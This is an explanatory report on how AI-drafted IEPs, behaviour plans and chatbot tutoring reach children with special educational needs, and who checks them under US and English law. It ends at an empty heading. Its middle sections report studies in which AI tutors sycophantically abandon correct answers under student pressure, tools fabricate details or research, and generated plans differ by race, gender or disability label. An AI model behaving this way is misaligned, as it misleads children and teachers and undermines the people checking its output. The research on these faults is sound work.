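# Human oversight of AI advice given to children with special educational needs: who checks it and how errors are caught

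## What AI advice reaches children with special educational needs, and what counts as human oversight of it?

Human oversight of AI advice in special education means that a person examines what an AI system has written to or about a child and has the power to change or stop it. Special education teachers in the United States now use AI systems to draft legal documents, pupils with disabilities talk to chatbots, and parents consult them when they disagree with a school. The usual safeguard proposed against errors is a human check, but how well it works depends on when the person checks and how much they know about the child.

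### The children, the plans and the software

A child has special educational needs (SEN) when a learning difficulty or disability calls for provision beyond what most pupils of the same age receive. Livewell Southend's *The definition of special educational needs and disabilities* explains that a child qualifies under English law by having significantly greater difficulty in learning than most children of that age, or a disability that prevents or hinders the child from using the facilities mainstream schools generally provide. People in England usually add disabilities to the label and write SEND, while Americans say special education. Stoke-on-Trent City Council's *Support in education* lists needs in communication, learning and thinking, social interaction, behaviour or emotional wellbeing, and physical or sensory access, so the same term covers a teenager with dyslexia and a six-year-old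 who does not speak.

In the United States, the central document is the individualized education program (IEP), which the federal Individuals with Disabilities Education Act (IDEA) requires for every public school pupil who qualifies for special education. It sets out the child's current level, the goals for the coming year and the services the school will provide, and it is legally binding (Foo Law Lab, *Schools Using AI Large Language Models to Meet Special Needs of Students*, 2025). About 8 million people aged 3 to 21 qualified in 2024 (Peetz Stephens, *How AI Tools Halved This District's IEP Prep Time*, 2026). A 504 plan, named after Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973, is for a disabled pupil who needs accommodations, such as extra time in tests, to take part as other pupils do.

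The nearest English equivalent of the IEP is the education, health and care plan (EHC plan). It is for children and young people up to 25 who need more than the SEN support available in school, according to the government's *Children with special educational needs and disabilities (SEND)*. In each school, a teacher known as the SENCO coordinates provision. The government plans to introduce Individual Support Plans, but their legal status was still unclear in autumn 2026, according to Mondaq's *Key Legal And Policy Changes For Schools In 2026/27*. The SEND reform bill will probably not appear before early 2027, according to Tes' *SEND reform bill unlikely to be published until new year* (2026).

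Schools also write behaviour plans, which tell adults how to prevent and respond to a particular child's difficult behaviour. A good plan starts from the function of the behaviour, meaning what the child gains from it, such as attention or escape from a task. Someone has to establish the function by watching the child.

Most of the AI systems relevant here are large language models (LLMs), which produce text by predicting likely continuations. An LLM asked for a reading goal for a ten-year-old with dyslexia will return something that resembles the reading goals in its training data. Its only information about that particular child is what someone typed in or what the school's software passed along. When that information is incomplete, the model may supply a fabricated detail, which is content presented as fact without any basis in the input, such as a test score nobody recorded. Blad (2025)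 reported in *Teachers Are Using AI to Help Write IEPs. Advocates Have Concerns* that AI apps sometimes make up research studies or misrepresent their findings.

### How the text gets to the child

AI advice can reach a child through a document that AI drafts for staff. Mesquite, a Texas school district with about 38,000 students, has a tool that combines a pupil's data from several school systems, flags attendance trends or subjects where the child is struggling, and helps the teacher draft the IEP. District officials told Peetz Stephens that the time per plan fell from as much as three hours to about 45 minutes, and that the tool points out empty fields instead of making up content to fill them. The draft affects the child's lessons, therapies and treatment by adults for a year, even if the child never reads it.

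A tool that converses with the child skips that intermediate step. When a fifteen-year-old with an IEP asks a chatbot on a school laptop to explain a maths problem, the answer appears before any adult has seen it. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US nonprofit that works on civil rights and technology, surveyed high school students about such conversations in 2025. *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025) reports that 73% of students with an IEP or 504 plan had had back-and-forth conversations with AI, compared with 63% of other students. Half of those with a plan did so at least once a week, compared with 30% of the rest. Among all students, with or without a plan, 42% said that they or a friend had turned to AI for mental health support.

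The last way AI advice reaches these children is through an adult who asks for it and acts on it. For example, a teaching assistant might type into her phone that a boy crawls under the table whenever writing starts, get four suggestions, and try one after lunch. Parents do this too. Arundel (2026), in *What is AI's role in the special education dispute resolution process?*, reported that a technical assistance center had issued a guide, with cautions, for parents who use AI in disagreements with schools. The school may have no record of such advice.

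### When a person can still step in

"Human in the loop" usually refers to review before use, in which an adult must approve, edit or reject the output before it affects the child. The adult can therefore still stop anything in the text. In NPR's *Overworked and understaffed* (2026), Mary Acebu, a Californian special education teacher who develops IEP goals with chatbots she customised, describes her routine as "double-checking everything". But this review comes too late to protect a child's name and diagnosis if a teacher has already typed them into a consumer chatbot. The company can collect that information and has probably stored it, according to a CDT paper that K-12 Dive summarised.

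With live monitoring, the tool answers the child at once while an adult watches or receives an alert. The adult therefore cannot stop the first bad answer from reaching the child, but can correct it with the child afterwards and prevent the next one. The effect depends on how quickly the adult responds. A teacher who looks over within a minute can correct a misleading explanation before the pupil has practised it. If nobody opens an alert about a Friday night conversation until Monday, the monitoring is in practice closer to an audit.

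Later audit means examining stored outputs, logs or the child's progress after the advice has been used. It cannot make up for a lost term, but it can lead staff to stop a strategy that is not working. It can also reveal a fault that the same tool is repeating for other children, which someone reviewing a single draft is unlikely to notice. Schools review IEPs annually, so an unsuitable goal that the first reader misses may shape most of a year's teaching unless somebody asks for a change sooner.

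These checks suit some paths better than others. A drafted IEP can pass through review and audit. A chatbot conversation moves too quickly for an adult to approve each answer, so an adult can review only the tool and its settings beforehand. The teaching assistant who asks for advice on her phone is also the person who checks it, and a colleague will find out only if she mentions it or the strategy visibly fails.

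An approval click is therefore weak evidence of oversight. The reviewer must be able to recognise errors, which for these children usually means knowing the child or having the child's records to hand, and must be free to reject the text. A manager who signs thirty plans in an afternoon for children she has never met has formally reviewed them before use but has provided little oversight.

### How many teachers use AI for these plans

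The standard figure for staff use comes from the same CDT research. Of the licensed special education teachers who answered, 57% reported AI use in developing or informing IEPs or 504 plans during the 2024-25 school year, against 39% a year earlier. The uses break down as follows:

| Use of AI, 2024-25 | Share of special education teachers |
|---|---|
| Identify trends in progress and help set goals | 31% |
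| Summarise the content of a plan | 30% |
| Choose specific accommodations | 28% |
| Write only the narrative portion | 21% |
| Write a plan in full | 15% |

CDT polled a small sample of 275 special education teachers online between June and August 2025. All of them taught grades 6 to 12 (roughly ages 11 to 18), so the figure leaves out elementary schools, and it covers only the United States.

The 18-point rise from 39% is too large to be due to chance in samples of this size (the 2024 sample had 378 teachers), but some of it may come from a change in CDT's question. In 2024, CDT asked whether teachers had "used ChatGPT or another generative AI platform" to help with IEPs. In 2025, it listed ways in which "AI can be used in class" and asked which had occurred in the teacher's class. The newer wording covers more kinds of software. The 2025 question also added 504 plans, but this seems to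 have mattered little, since CDT asked part of the sample about IEPs alone and got similar results.

Laird and colleagues call the difference in wording slight, and it may be, but definitions greatly affect figures like these. CDT puts AI use among all teachers at 85% for 2024-25, counting anyone who ticked at least one item on a list, while Education Week's *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next* (2026) gives a figure of 61% for 2025. It is safe to conclude that AI use for these plans grew, but less safe to conclude that it grew by 18 points.

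The current figure is also unclear. Education Week found that 62% of teachers in general were using AI in autumn 2026, almost unchanged from a year earlier, although a RAND survey cited in the same article found that AI use for maths teaching had risen from 45% to 74%. Neither result is about special education, and at the end of October 2026 Peetz Stephens was still quoting CDT's 57% as the national figure.

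### What the 15% does and does not mean

In May 2026 NPR described the teachers in the last row of the table as "relying entirely on AI" to develop IEPs. Foster (2026) went further in *More Than Half of Special Ed Teachers Now Use AI*, an article on SpecialNeeds.com, writing that the 15% used AI "with no human review". The article also dates CDT's results to 20 May 2026, the day of the NPR story, but CDT had published them in October 2025. Its byline carries the description "Virtual Author".

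CDT did not ask about this. The answer option was "To write an IEP and/or 504 plan in full", and the published results on IEPs don't cover what the teacher did with the text afterwards. The 15% would include any teacher who had a chatbot write an entire plan, whether they spent an hour correcting it or pasted it in unread. The group is about 41 people, and the survey doesn't show how many of them checked the plan. It also doesn't show whether teachers who took only part of a plan from a chatbot, such as a list of accommodations, checked that part.

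Ariana Aboulafia, who leads CDT's work on disability rights in technology, warns in Government Technology's *AI Gains Ground in Special Ed, Raising Legal and Ethical Concerns* that the survey does not show what share of teachers develop IEPs "in their totality" with AI, since some use it only for the narrative or for ideas. Her explanation fits the 57% figure well, but it doesn't settle how to read the 15% figure, which is about whole plans.

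In a paper quoted by Government Technology, CDT raises the concern that some tools produce a complete plan from "very little student-specific information", and that staff can paste it in whole. Without significant editing, such a plan would probably fail IDEA's requirement that each IEP fit the individual child. There is indirect reason for concern about that editing, because only 17% of teachers in the survey said their AI training had covered how to monitor and check AI systems. That figure is for all 806 teachers in the sample, most of whom do not work in special education.

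### Why checking is harder for these children

A reviewer can often check ordinary school material from the page alone, because a wrong answer in a maths worksheet is wrong for every pupil. In a behaviour plan, the same sentence may be right for one child and harmful for another. Suppose a boy goes under the table in class, and the AI suggests moving him to a quiet corner until he is calm. If noise has overwhelmed him, that may help. If he is trying to get out of writing, the quiet corner lets him do so, and he will probably go under the table again tomorrow. The advice reads the same in both cases, so the reviewer needs to know the function of the behaviour, which will be in the draft only if someone who watched the boy put it there.

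Aboulafia extends this criticism to the technology itself. She told NPR that AI works by finding patterns across many cases, which makes it to some degree "inherently incompatible" with writing plans that by law must fit one child. This is too strong if it implies that plans were individual before AI. Teachers have long used software with drop-down menus of ready-made goals. Olivia Coleman, a special education researcher at the University of Central Florida, told Blad that among 1,100 anonymised IEPs from before consumer AI, she can often recognise a cluster written by one teacher from its repeated language. LLMs may make stock goals harder for a reader to notice. A stock goal from a menu tends to look generic, but an LLM can tailor its wording to the child's interests and reading level.

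The other difficulty is that the child may be unable to say that something is wrong. Most pupils will complain that the work is too easy or that a rule makes no sense, and teachers rely on this more than they may realise. But communication is one of the areas of need in this group. A child who does not speak, or who has learned to go along with whatever adults propose, either gives no such signal or gives it through behaviour that adults have to interpret. When bad advice fails, its effects can also be mistaken for the disability. If a boy makes no progress towards a goal that was wrong for him from the start, adults can easily blame his known difficulty with learning.

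This is an inference from the children's needs, not from a measured rate of missed errors. It also applies to some children much more than others. Many teenagers with dyslexia can explain precisely what is wrong with their support, and 394 students with an IEP or 504 plan answered CDT's online survey. But those students were in grades 9 to 12 and able to take part online, so the survey probably missed the children least able to object.

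## What kinds of errors does the advice contain, and who is in a position to see them?

Reviewers need different knowledge to notice different errors in AI advice. Anyone who reads a draft carefully will catch a wrong name, but a goal that is too easy for a particular girl looks fine to everyone who has not taught her. If a tool writes stricter plans for some groups of children than for others, each plan can look fine on its own, and a reviewer has to compare plans across groups to see the difference.

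| What the reviewer needs | Example of an error | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| The text alone | The plan uses a pupil name that nobody supplied | Anyone who reads to the end |
| Subject knowledge | A strategy rests on a myth about autism | Teachers and therapists with training in that area |
| Knowledge of this child | The plan lists a fear of noise that the child does not have | Parents, staff who work with the child, the child |
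| Many outputs to compare | Boys get an interest in science and girls do not | The school district, the software company, outside testers |
| The child's progress over time | A weak reader gets easier texts all year and falls further behind | Whoever keeps the records and reads them |

The same kind of mistake can belong in different rows of the table. A reviewer can tell from the draft alone that something is wrong if it says a boy cannot yet read but reports an above-average reading score. If the draft gives a believable score that nobody recorded, the reviewer has to open the child's file to find the error.

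When advice is reviewed before use, one adult normally reads one draft at a time. The reviewer usually has some training and may have known the child for several months, but she does not see the other drafts the tool wrote that week and cannot know how the advice will work out next term.

### Errors on the page

Students at Georgetown University's Foo Law Lab ran the tests most relevant to these children, in a study the university posted in August 2025. They tried the online demos of two IEP generators, MagicSchool and Playground IEP. A teacher types a description of a pupil, and the tool returns a full plan within seconds. The students used their own descriptions, so the results cover what the tools wrote but not how the plans affected any child.

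Some faults were easy to see. When a description left out the grade and the topic, a Playground tool assumed a fifth-grader (about ten years old) who needed a goal on self-regulation, and the assumption appeared in the output. Playground's behaviour plan generator gave the name Jordan to an unnamed 16-year-old with a chronic illness, and another of its plans was for a "hypothetical" 11-year-old.

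A teacher who reads the whole draft would catch all of these errors, but only because the tool's guesses are visible in it. If the tool had put "grade 5" in the right box without comment, the teacher would have needed to know the child's grade to check it. For a less familiar item, such as a reading level, she would have needed to look at the child's file.

Software can find some of the cruder faults. Chen and Ou (2026), in *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion*, built a system that drafts goals for Taiwanese preschool children. Their program rejected practice transcripts that contained leftover instructions or a chatbot's refusal. Such filters cannot check whether a well-formed sentence about a child is true. The score Chen and Ou used to compare their system with GPT-5.4 and other recent models does not test this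 either, because it measures how closely a draft resembles one written by experts.

The success criteria in the Georgetown tests are harder to judge. Nearly all the plans from both tools required the pupil to perform a skill correctly 80% of the time. That may suit a goal about reading common words, but it is dangerously low for crossing a road, because the child would cross unsafely one time in five. A reviewer who thinks about the particular skill can question the figure, but she is less likely to notice that the tool uses it for almost every pupil, especially as critics have long made the same complaint about plans written by people.

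The tests used demo versions from 2025, which both companies have probably changed since. Foo Law Lab's summary gives examples but no error rates. The tests show that such errors occur in this kind of software, but a school can't tell from them how often the errors will occur in the version it buys today.

### Errors that take training to see

Advice can also be wrong about the disability itself. Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel (2026), in *When Machines Get It Wrong*, gave a 30-item test on autism to 178 people in Spain and to GPT-4, Claude and Gemini. The people accepted fewer myths than the models did. But *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) reports that people accepted more myths than models did about psychology in general, such as the idea that everyone is either left-brained or right-brained.

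Neither result is strong evidence about daily use, because a teacher seldom asks an AI whether a statement is true. A teacher who believes that a pupil is right-brained asks for lesson ideas for a right-brained pupil. Richter, Spitzer and colleagues (2025) compared the two situations in *Large language models outperform humans in identifying neuromyths but show sycophantic behavior*. LLMs were better than people at identifying false statements about the brain when each statement stood alone, but they struggled to point out the same misconceptions inside practical questions. Richter and colleagues say this is probably due to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy. Telling the model to correct unsupported assumptions reduced the problem.

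Human review can miss this kind of error because the teacher who typed the mistaken belief is often the person who checks the answer, and the answer agrees with her. A colleague with better training might spot the myth at once, if the school routinely has one check the draft.

Pupils bring mistaken ideas to a chatbot too. Arvin (2025), in *Check My Work?*, measured what happens when they do, using simulated students and five OpenAI models from the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families. Each model answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects several times, with different prompts. The control prompt contained only the question and the options. In the other prompts, the student also mentioned an answer, for example by asking "Is it" followed by one of the options, or named two options as possibilities.

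Accuracy fell by as much as 15 percentage points when the student mentioned a wrong answer, and rose by about as much when the student mentioned the right one. The smallest model, GPT-4.1-nano, switched to an option the student had mentioned most often, in 18.8% of cases. On one question, the model gave the correct answer a probability of 64% when the student offered no guess, and 1% when the student suggested a particular wrong answer. The larger models switched less often, but the newer GPT-4.1 did so more than the older GPT-4o (6.2% against 4.4%).

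The 15 points are not an error rate for classroom tutors, because Arvin required the models to reply with a single letter, so they could not explain or ask the student a question, and none of the simulated students had SEN. Companies that sell tutoring software also add their own instructions. The direction of the effect is still worrying, since the student who most needs correcting gets the worse answer. A child whose learning difficulty leads them to guess wrong more often than their classmates would meet this fault more often, though Arvin did not measure that.

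In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as tutors with 360 misconceptions from six school and university subjects. After each misconception came up, a simulated student pressed the tutor to agree by claiming that class notes supported the error, begging not to be told it was wrong, or justifying it with advanced jargon that did not fit the lesson. Both models gave up correct explanations in some of these exchanges. GPT-5.2 was more vulnerable to the appeals to authority and feelings than to the jargon, which often misled Claude. Kasneci and Kasneci caution that testing two models cannot show how common the problem is across tutoring products.

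The results were also hard to score, because a reply that gently corrects the user can sound much like one that gently gives in, and the two automated judges sometimes disagreed. A teacher who skims a pupil's chat would face the same difficulty. The exchange is friendly, the pupil seems content, and the mistake may be in one clause of the fourth reply. The teacher can find it if she knows the subject and reads that far, but the pupil is unlikely to, because he asked about something he did not know.

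Training also matters when teachers check drafts themselves. Common Sense Media (2025), a US nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, assessed four AI assistants for teachers: MagicSchool, Curipod, Khanmigo's Teacher Assistant and Gemini in Google Classroom. It judged that experienced teachers can usually spot subtle bias or content that doesn't fit the order in which children learn, while novices tend to rely too heavily on the output (quoted in Government Technology's *What Are the Risks of AI Assistants for Teachers?*, 2025). This is plausible, but it is a judgement about teachers in general and includes no count of the errors either group caught.

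### Errors that one plan cannot reveal

The Georgetown students entered the same descriptions repeatedly and never got the same plan twice. Changes in wording alone would be harmless, but the provision changed too. For a 10-year-old Jewish pupil with ADHD, one version offered a quiet space for prayer and permission to observe religious holidays. Another had no section on religion and instead included a monthly cultural and religious discussion group to improve social skills.

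A teacher who received either plan would see a complete document. She could object to the discussion group if she knew the family, but she could not tell from the plan that generating it again would have produced different support. Because an IEP is binding, the services a child is entitled to can then depend on chance.

The students also found differences by gender when they compared plans. They gave MagicSchool descriptions of two autistic pupils that were identical apart from gender and mentioned no interests. The boy's plan listed strengths in technology and science, but the girl's did not. Playground's social science goals for a girl included the role of women in history, and its goals for a boy had no equivalent. A teacher who knows that the boy dislikes computers might delete those invented strengths from his plan. If he likes computers, the plan will seem perceptive, and she'll have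 even less reason to wonder what the tool writes about girls.

Foo Law Lab got a different plan every time, even from identical descriptions, so a difference between one boy's plan and one girl's, as in these examples, could be due to chance rather than bias. To show that gender caused the difference, testers would have to run each version of the description many times and compare the two sets of plans.

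Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* (2025) reports that Common Sense Media tested whether AI behaviour plans vary with the pupil's name. The researchers wrote one prompt about an imaginary pupil who struggled with reading and behaved aggressively, a description that would fit many children with SEN and some without. They ran it in the behaviour plan tools in MagicSchool and Gemini, 50 times with names that Americans associate with white children and 50 times with names they associate with Black children, divided equally between boys' and girls' names.

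Across the whole set, the plans for Black-coded names were more punitive, though the published examples from Gemini are mild. Annie's plan emphasised "consistent non-escalating responses" to aggression and consistent positive reinforcement. Lakeesha's called for "immediate" responses and reinforcement of desired behaviour. Kareem's covered defining expectations and teaching replacement behaviours, but not reinforcement or how to respond to aggression.

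A teacher could defend any one of these plans. Robbie Torney, who directs AI programs at Common Sense Media, said in *Are AI Teacher Assistants Reliable?* (Prothero, 2025) that he thought the individual plans for Black-coded names were "pretty good" when he read them. He noticed the differences only when he compared the full sets of plans.

Google and MagicSchool both said they could not replicate the findings. Google still switched off the Google Classroom shortcut that prompted teachers to generate behaviour strategies, which it said was a precaution while it did more testing. MagicSchool said that it warns users about bias and tells them not to enter pupils' names, and that it was working with Common Sense Media on detecting bias. A failed replication may mean that the pattern was weak, or that the company used a different prompt or a later version of the model. The examples in the press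 aren't enough to tell which explanation is right or how large the average difference was.

Whatever the size of the effect, a class teacher can't find this sort of error by reading more carefully, because it doesn't appear in the plan she is reading. A district that stores its drafts could look for it, and so could the software company. Common Sense Media's *AI Teacher Assistants* advises teachers not to generate IEPs or behaviour plans with AI, for the separate reason that such documents need information from many sources over a long period. The organisation's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) of Google's school version of Gemini did, however, find subtle biases in lesson plans.

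### What a diagnosis does to the advice

A teacher who follows the instruction to leave out names still has to tell the tool about the disability. In an LLM's training data, the word "autistic" often appears near descriptions of certain traits. If the prompt says little else about the child, the model fills in those traits. In the Georgetown tests, MagicSchool's generator did this for an autistic pupil, adding social communication issues, sensory problems and trouble with transitions (moving from one activity to the next), none of which the students had entered.

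Many autistic children do have these difficulties, so the additions will often be right, and the wrong ones are hard to catch. A parent or teaching assistant can say that this girl moves between lessons without trouble, but a reviewer who knows only the diagnosis will find the list convincing.

Telling a model that a student has a learning disability can also make its advice less demanding. Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026), in *Marked Pedagogies*, had four LLMs comment on 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders, who are about 13 or 14. For one set of comments, they left the essays unchanged but added a sentence to the prompt saying that the student had a learning disability. In those comments, the models gave more praise and less substantive criticism, and used words such as "great", "easier", "shorter" and "simpler" more often and words such as "reasoning", "analysis" and "argument"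 less often.

To measure the change, the researchers took the 20 words most typical of feedback to students with the label. These made up about 3.3% of the counted words in feedback without the label and 6.6% in feedback with it. Because the researchers had chosen the words by comparing the same two sets of feedback, some increase was inevitable. The doubling therefore describes the size of the shift but does not independently confirm it.

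One pupil with a learning disability may need to work on writing shorter sentences, but a year of that advice would teach very little to a pupil with dyslexia who argues brilliantly. A teacher who sees only the comment "Great start! Try a shorter sentence" has no reason to object. To spot the problem, she would need to see what the tool wrote about the same essay without the learning disability label. Her own expectations may not help either, since Tan and colleagues cite earlier research in which teachers also expected less of students with learning disabilities.

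The study also tested names without any description. Names affected the feedback less, and less consistently, than explicit labels did, so removing only the names from prompts probably leaves the larger influence in place, at least for comments on essays.

The largest test of AI advice to autistic users concerns adults. In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) collected 345,000 responses from six LLMs to everyday dilemmas, each with two reasonable options. In a typical dilemma, the user was tired after work and unsure whether to join colleagues for drinks. They asked each question with and without a statement that the user was autistic. Disclosure made the models about 2.4 times as likely, on average, to recommend turning down a social invitation. Claude 3.5 Haiku recommended this 15.5% of the time without disclosure and 74.4% with it. The models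 also steered autistic users away from confrontations, new experiences and dates.

Disclosure made a significant difference in half of the 72 combinations of model and stereotype, and almost none where the stereotype was low intelligence. Wohn and colleagues also showed examples to 11 autistic adults. Some found the cautious advice supportive, while others called it infantilising or worried that it would keep people from the company they needed. So a shift in advice is an error only when it doesn't suit the person, and recognising that again takes someone who knows them.

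The study included no children and its dilemmas were mostly about friends and work, so applying the finding to schools is an inference. If the same tendency affects classroom advice, the AI might suggest excusing an autistic pupil from group work in October, the school trip in March and the play in June. Each suggestion would look considerate on its own, and only someone who saw all three would notice how few activities the pupil had left.

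The models in both studies were also old or small by autumn 2026. Education Week made this point about the essay study, but added that school products such as MagicSchool commonly run on models of that generation. Neither study tested how the newest models advise a teacher about a particular child with autism, ADHD or dyslexia.

### Errors that appear only as the child's progress does

Some advice is sound for a day but harmful if followed for a year. Torney gave Prothero the example of tools that rewrite a text at an easier level. A struggling reader may need an easier text to follow one science lesson. But a pupil who gets only easier texts all year never practises on material for his grade and makes no progress towards it, even though every worksheet could pass review.

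Behaviour plans can fail in the same way. In an invented case, Owen is nine, has dyslexia and tears up worksheets. His new teacher tells a chatbot that he destroys his work and becomes upset, and asks for a plan. The plan is clear and kind. It says that whenever Owen tears up a worksheet, an adult should speak to him calmly, take him to a quiet corner, let him stay until he has settled and praise him for calming down. The goal is for him to be calm within five minutes four times out of five.

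The deputy head, who approves the school's behaviour plans but has met Owen only twice, finds nothing to correct. The steps are practical, the tone is respectful, and the goal is measurable.

The teaching assistant has meanwhile kept a notebook for two weeks, recording what happened just before each incident, what Owen did and what the adults did next. All eight incidents began within a few minutes of a written worksheet and ended with the worksheet gone and no writing done. Noise is an unlikely cause, because Owen sat through noisy art and PE lessons without trouble and one incident happened in a nearly silent library.

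The plan is clearly a mistake when read alongside the notebook. Owen tears up the paper to escape writing, and it works. Under the plan it will work every time, because an adult will lead him away from the desk. Psychologists call this negative reinforcement, in which a behaviour becomes more frequent because it removes something unpleasant. The praise for calming down comes after he has already got out of the task.

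Suppose the school goes ahead. In the next two weeks Owen tears up 14 worksheets and spends about ten minutes in the corner each time, so he misses more than two hours of lessons. He is calm within five minutes on 13 of the 14 occasions, which easily meets the goal. A reviewer who checks only the goal will renew the plan. Counting torn worksheets or finished writing would reveal the failure. Even then, the rise from eight to 14 could have another explanation, such as harder writing tasks that fortnight, and the SENCO would want to see whether the incidents still follow writing before she changes the plan.

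If they do, a more promising plan would make the writing manageable and ensure that tearing no longer ends the task. Owen might dictate some answers or start with two sentences instead of a page. Adults could teach him to use a card to ask for a short break, then bring him back to a small part of the same task. The plan might keep the quiet corner as a place he can ask to go.

The chatbot could well have suggested all this if the teacher had typed in the notebook entries. Its answer was reasonable given the description, which left out when the tearing happened. The deputy head could not tell from the finished plan that this information was missing, and the teaching assistant who had collected it never saw the plan.

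## Who is required to check the advice?

The deputy head who approved Owen's plan probably broke no rule about AI, because English law on special educational needs doesn't mention it. IDEA, the American law on IEPs, doesn't mention it either. Binding law in both countries sets out who decides on a child's support, but the instruction to check what an AI has written comes mostly from guidance, and a school seldom faces a penalty just for ignoring guidance.

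### The American team that decides

Under IDEA, a team decides what goes into a child's IEP. Its members are the parents, at least one special education teacher, at least one general classroom teacher if the child is or may be in ordinary classes, a district representative who knows what resources are available, and someone who can explain what the evaluation results mean for teaching. The child attends where appropriate. The team must consider the child's strengths and needs, the parents' concerns and the latest evaluation.

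The IEP team should be well suited to check an AI draft, because the parents know the child, the teachers know the subject matter, and at least one member understands the test results. But IDEA doesn't require anyone to compare the draft with the child's records, or the school to send parents the draft before the meeting. The special education teacher who generated the text may be the only person who has read all of it.

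Long before teachers had LLMs, the US Department of Education accepted that staff may bring a draft to the meeting if they make clear to parents that it is open to discussion. An AI draft therefore has no legal force until the team adopts it, and staff who present it as settled put the district at risk. In Deal v. Hamilton County Board of Education (2004), a federal appeals court ruled against a Tennessee district that had in effect rejected an intensive autism programme before meeting the boy's parents. The parents attended the meetings, but nothing they said could have changed the result. A district could repeat this mistake if its AI tool proposed only the district's usual services and staff refused to depart from the draft.

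IDEA sets no penalty for failing to check the draft. Parents can challenge the plan itself on the ground that it doesn't give the child a realistic chance of appropriate progress. They can also object to how the team reached it, but a procedural fault counts only if it deprived the child of an appropriate education or educational benefit, or seriously limited the parents' part in the decision. A plan that nobody read will therefore probably stand if it suits the child, and a bad plan will also stand if the parents don't notice what is wrong with it.

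IDEA doesn't require a school to tell parents that it used AI either. The closest requirement is that, before changing a child's provision, the school must send a written notice describing every assessment, record or report behind the proposal. If an AI analysis of a child's progress led staff to cut her reading support, her parents could argue that the notice should mention it. Their argument would be much weaker if a teacher had only used a chatbot to tidy the teacher's own sentences.

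### What Ohio's guidance adds

State guidance can go further on disclosure. The Ohio Department of Education and Workforce's web page *Ohio's AI in Education Strategy*, last updated in December 2025, recommends that schools tell families when AI helps staff develop an IEP, an evaluation report or a related document. It also recommends that everyone on the IEP team, including families, understand what AI can and cannot do. The page sets out no consequence for a school that does not disclose its use of AI.

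The department leaves final decisions to the IEP team but gives it little guidance on what to check. It lists eight uses of AI for developing an IEP, and the only condition it sets is "professional validation" of ideas for instruction and accommodations. It also allows AI to develop annual goals from the description of the child's current level, without requiring this validation.

The department also suggests using AI to combine several team members' accounts of a child's current level into one, which could remove evidence that a reviewer needs. Suppose Owen's teaching assistant wrote that he tears up worksheets when he has to write, and his teacher wrote that he gets upset and destroys his work. The summary might keep only the teacher's version and leave out that this happens when he has to write. The teaching assistant could spot the omission by comparing the summary with her notes, so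 the people who wrote the accounts are better placed to check it than whoever chairs the meeting.

Ohio advises districts to define how staff may use AI in IEPs, evaluation reports, progress reports and notices to parents. It also expects educators to review a tool's strengths and weaknesses before the district approves it. That review at least gives someone other than the individual teacher a reason to test the software.

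### Colorado's definition of a real review

A new Colorado law defines what a proper human check involves, but that definition probably doesn't cover the schools that write most IEPs. The governor signed the law, Senate Bill 26-189, on 14 May 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and replaces the state's 2024 AI Act, whose main duties never applied.

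The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) defines "meaningful human review" as review by a trained person with the authority to approve, change or override a decision. The reviewer must consider the available primary evidence and must not "default to the system output". The reviewer also needs enough information to understand the system's purpose, its limitations, the kinds of data it used and the factors that mattered most. By this standard, the deputy head did not review Owen's plan, because the primary evidence was in a notebook she never saw.

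The person affected has a right to such a review only after an adverse outcome, such as the loss of a service, and only if they ask for it. Even then, the organisation need only provide it as far as is "commercially reasonable". The law also excludes classroom personalisation and tools that people use solely to draft or summarise information for human review of administrative processing. It probably wouldn't cover software that words an IEP, but it might cover software that recommends ending a child's speech therapy.

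Public schools may be exempt. According to Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026), the state's Department of Law wrote in October that the Act does not apply to state and local governments. If that includes school districts, the best legal definition of a check does not apply to those who most need it.

Where the Act does apply, families cannot sue under it. Only the attorney general can enforce the review right, usually after giving the organisation 60 days to fix the problem. Colorado adopted its detailed rules on 19 November 2026, but a federal court order temporarily restricts enforcement while a lawsuit continues, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

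### England: a statutory plan and a training module

The Children and Families Act 2014 makes the local authority, not the school, responsible for an EHC plan. The authority must seek advice from the parents, the school, an educational psychologist, and health and social care professionals, and let the parents comment on a draft. AI is most likely to enter the plan through one of these written contributions. Once the plan is final, the authority is legally required to secure the special educational provision in it, including any that is based on an error everyone missed.

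Advice on AI itself comes from training videos, whose transcripts appeared in May 2026 as the Department for Education's *The safe and effective use of AI in education* (2026). The Chiltern Learning Trust, a group of English schools, developed the materials with the Chartered College of Teaching and worked closely with the Department for Education (DfE). Kenney's *DfE guidance suggests schools use AI to draft SEND support plans* reports that schools and others had downloaded them more than 44,000 times since June 2025. The materials are guidance, so skipping the checks they recommend does not itself break the law.

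Staff learn a routine called FACTS: focus prompts, analyse outputs, check for bias, tailor suitability and strengthen prompts. The first and last steps cover what the user types, so staff check the AI's output in the middle three.

Staff analyse an output by comparing its claims with trusted sources, which the module illustrates with curriculum documents, exam board specifications and professional guidance. Staff would find a mistake in a history lesson this way, but not an invented reading score. The bias check should catch a stereotype written into a plan, but a teacher checking one plan cannot find the differences that Common Sense Media saw only across whole sets of plans.

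Tailoring is the step closest to what these children need, because it accounts for the AI not knowing the pupil. But the module mentions adjusting only reading level, examples, tone and format. Owen's plan needed a different strategy, and better wording would have made the existing strategy more convincing.

Victoria Hedlund, an AI bias researcher who appears in the videos, has a more useful suggestion for a case like Owen's. She advises staff to ask the AI after every output what assumptions it has made. The chatbot might have answered that it assumed Owen tears up his work because he is upset, and the teacher could have asked the teaching assistant whether that was right. The list may be incomplete, since LLMs can explain their own output poorly, but it gives the reviewer something specific to check.

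The module also gives the example of a teaching assistant who runs a reading group and uses an approved tool to turn her handwritten notes into a summary for the class teacher. She then compares the summary with what she observed and adds anything missing. She is the right person to check it because she watched the children herself and can recognise a fabricated detail that the class teacher would have to take on trust.

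#### The uses it rules out

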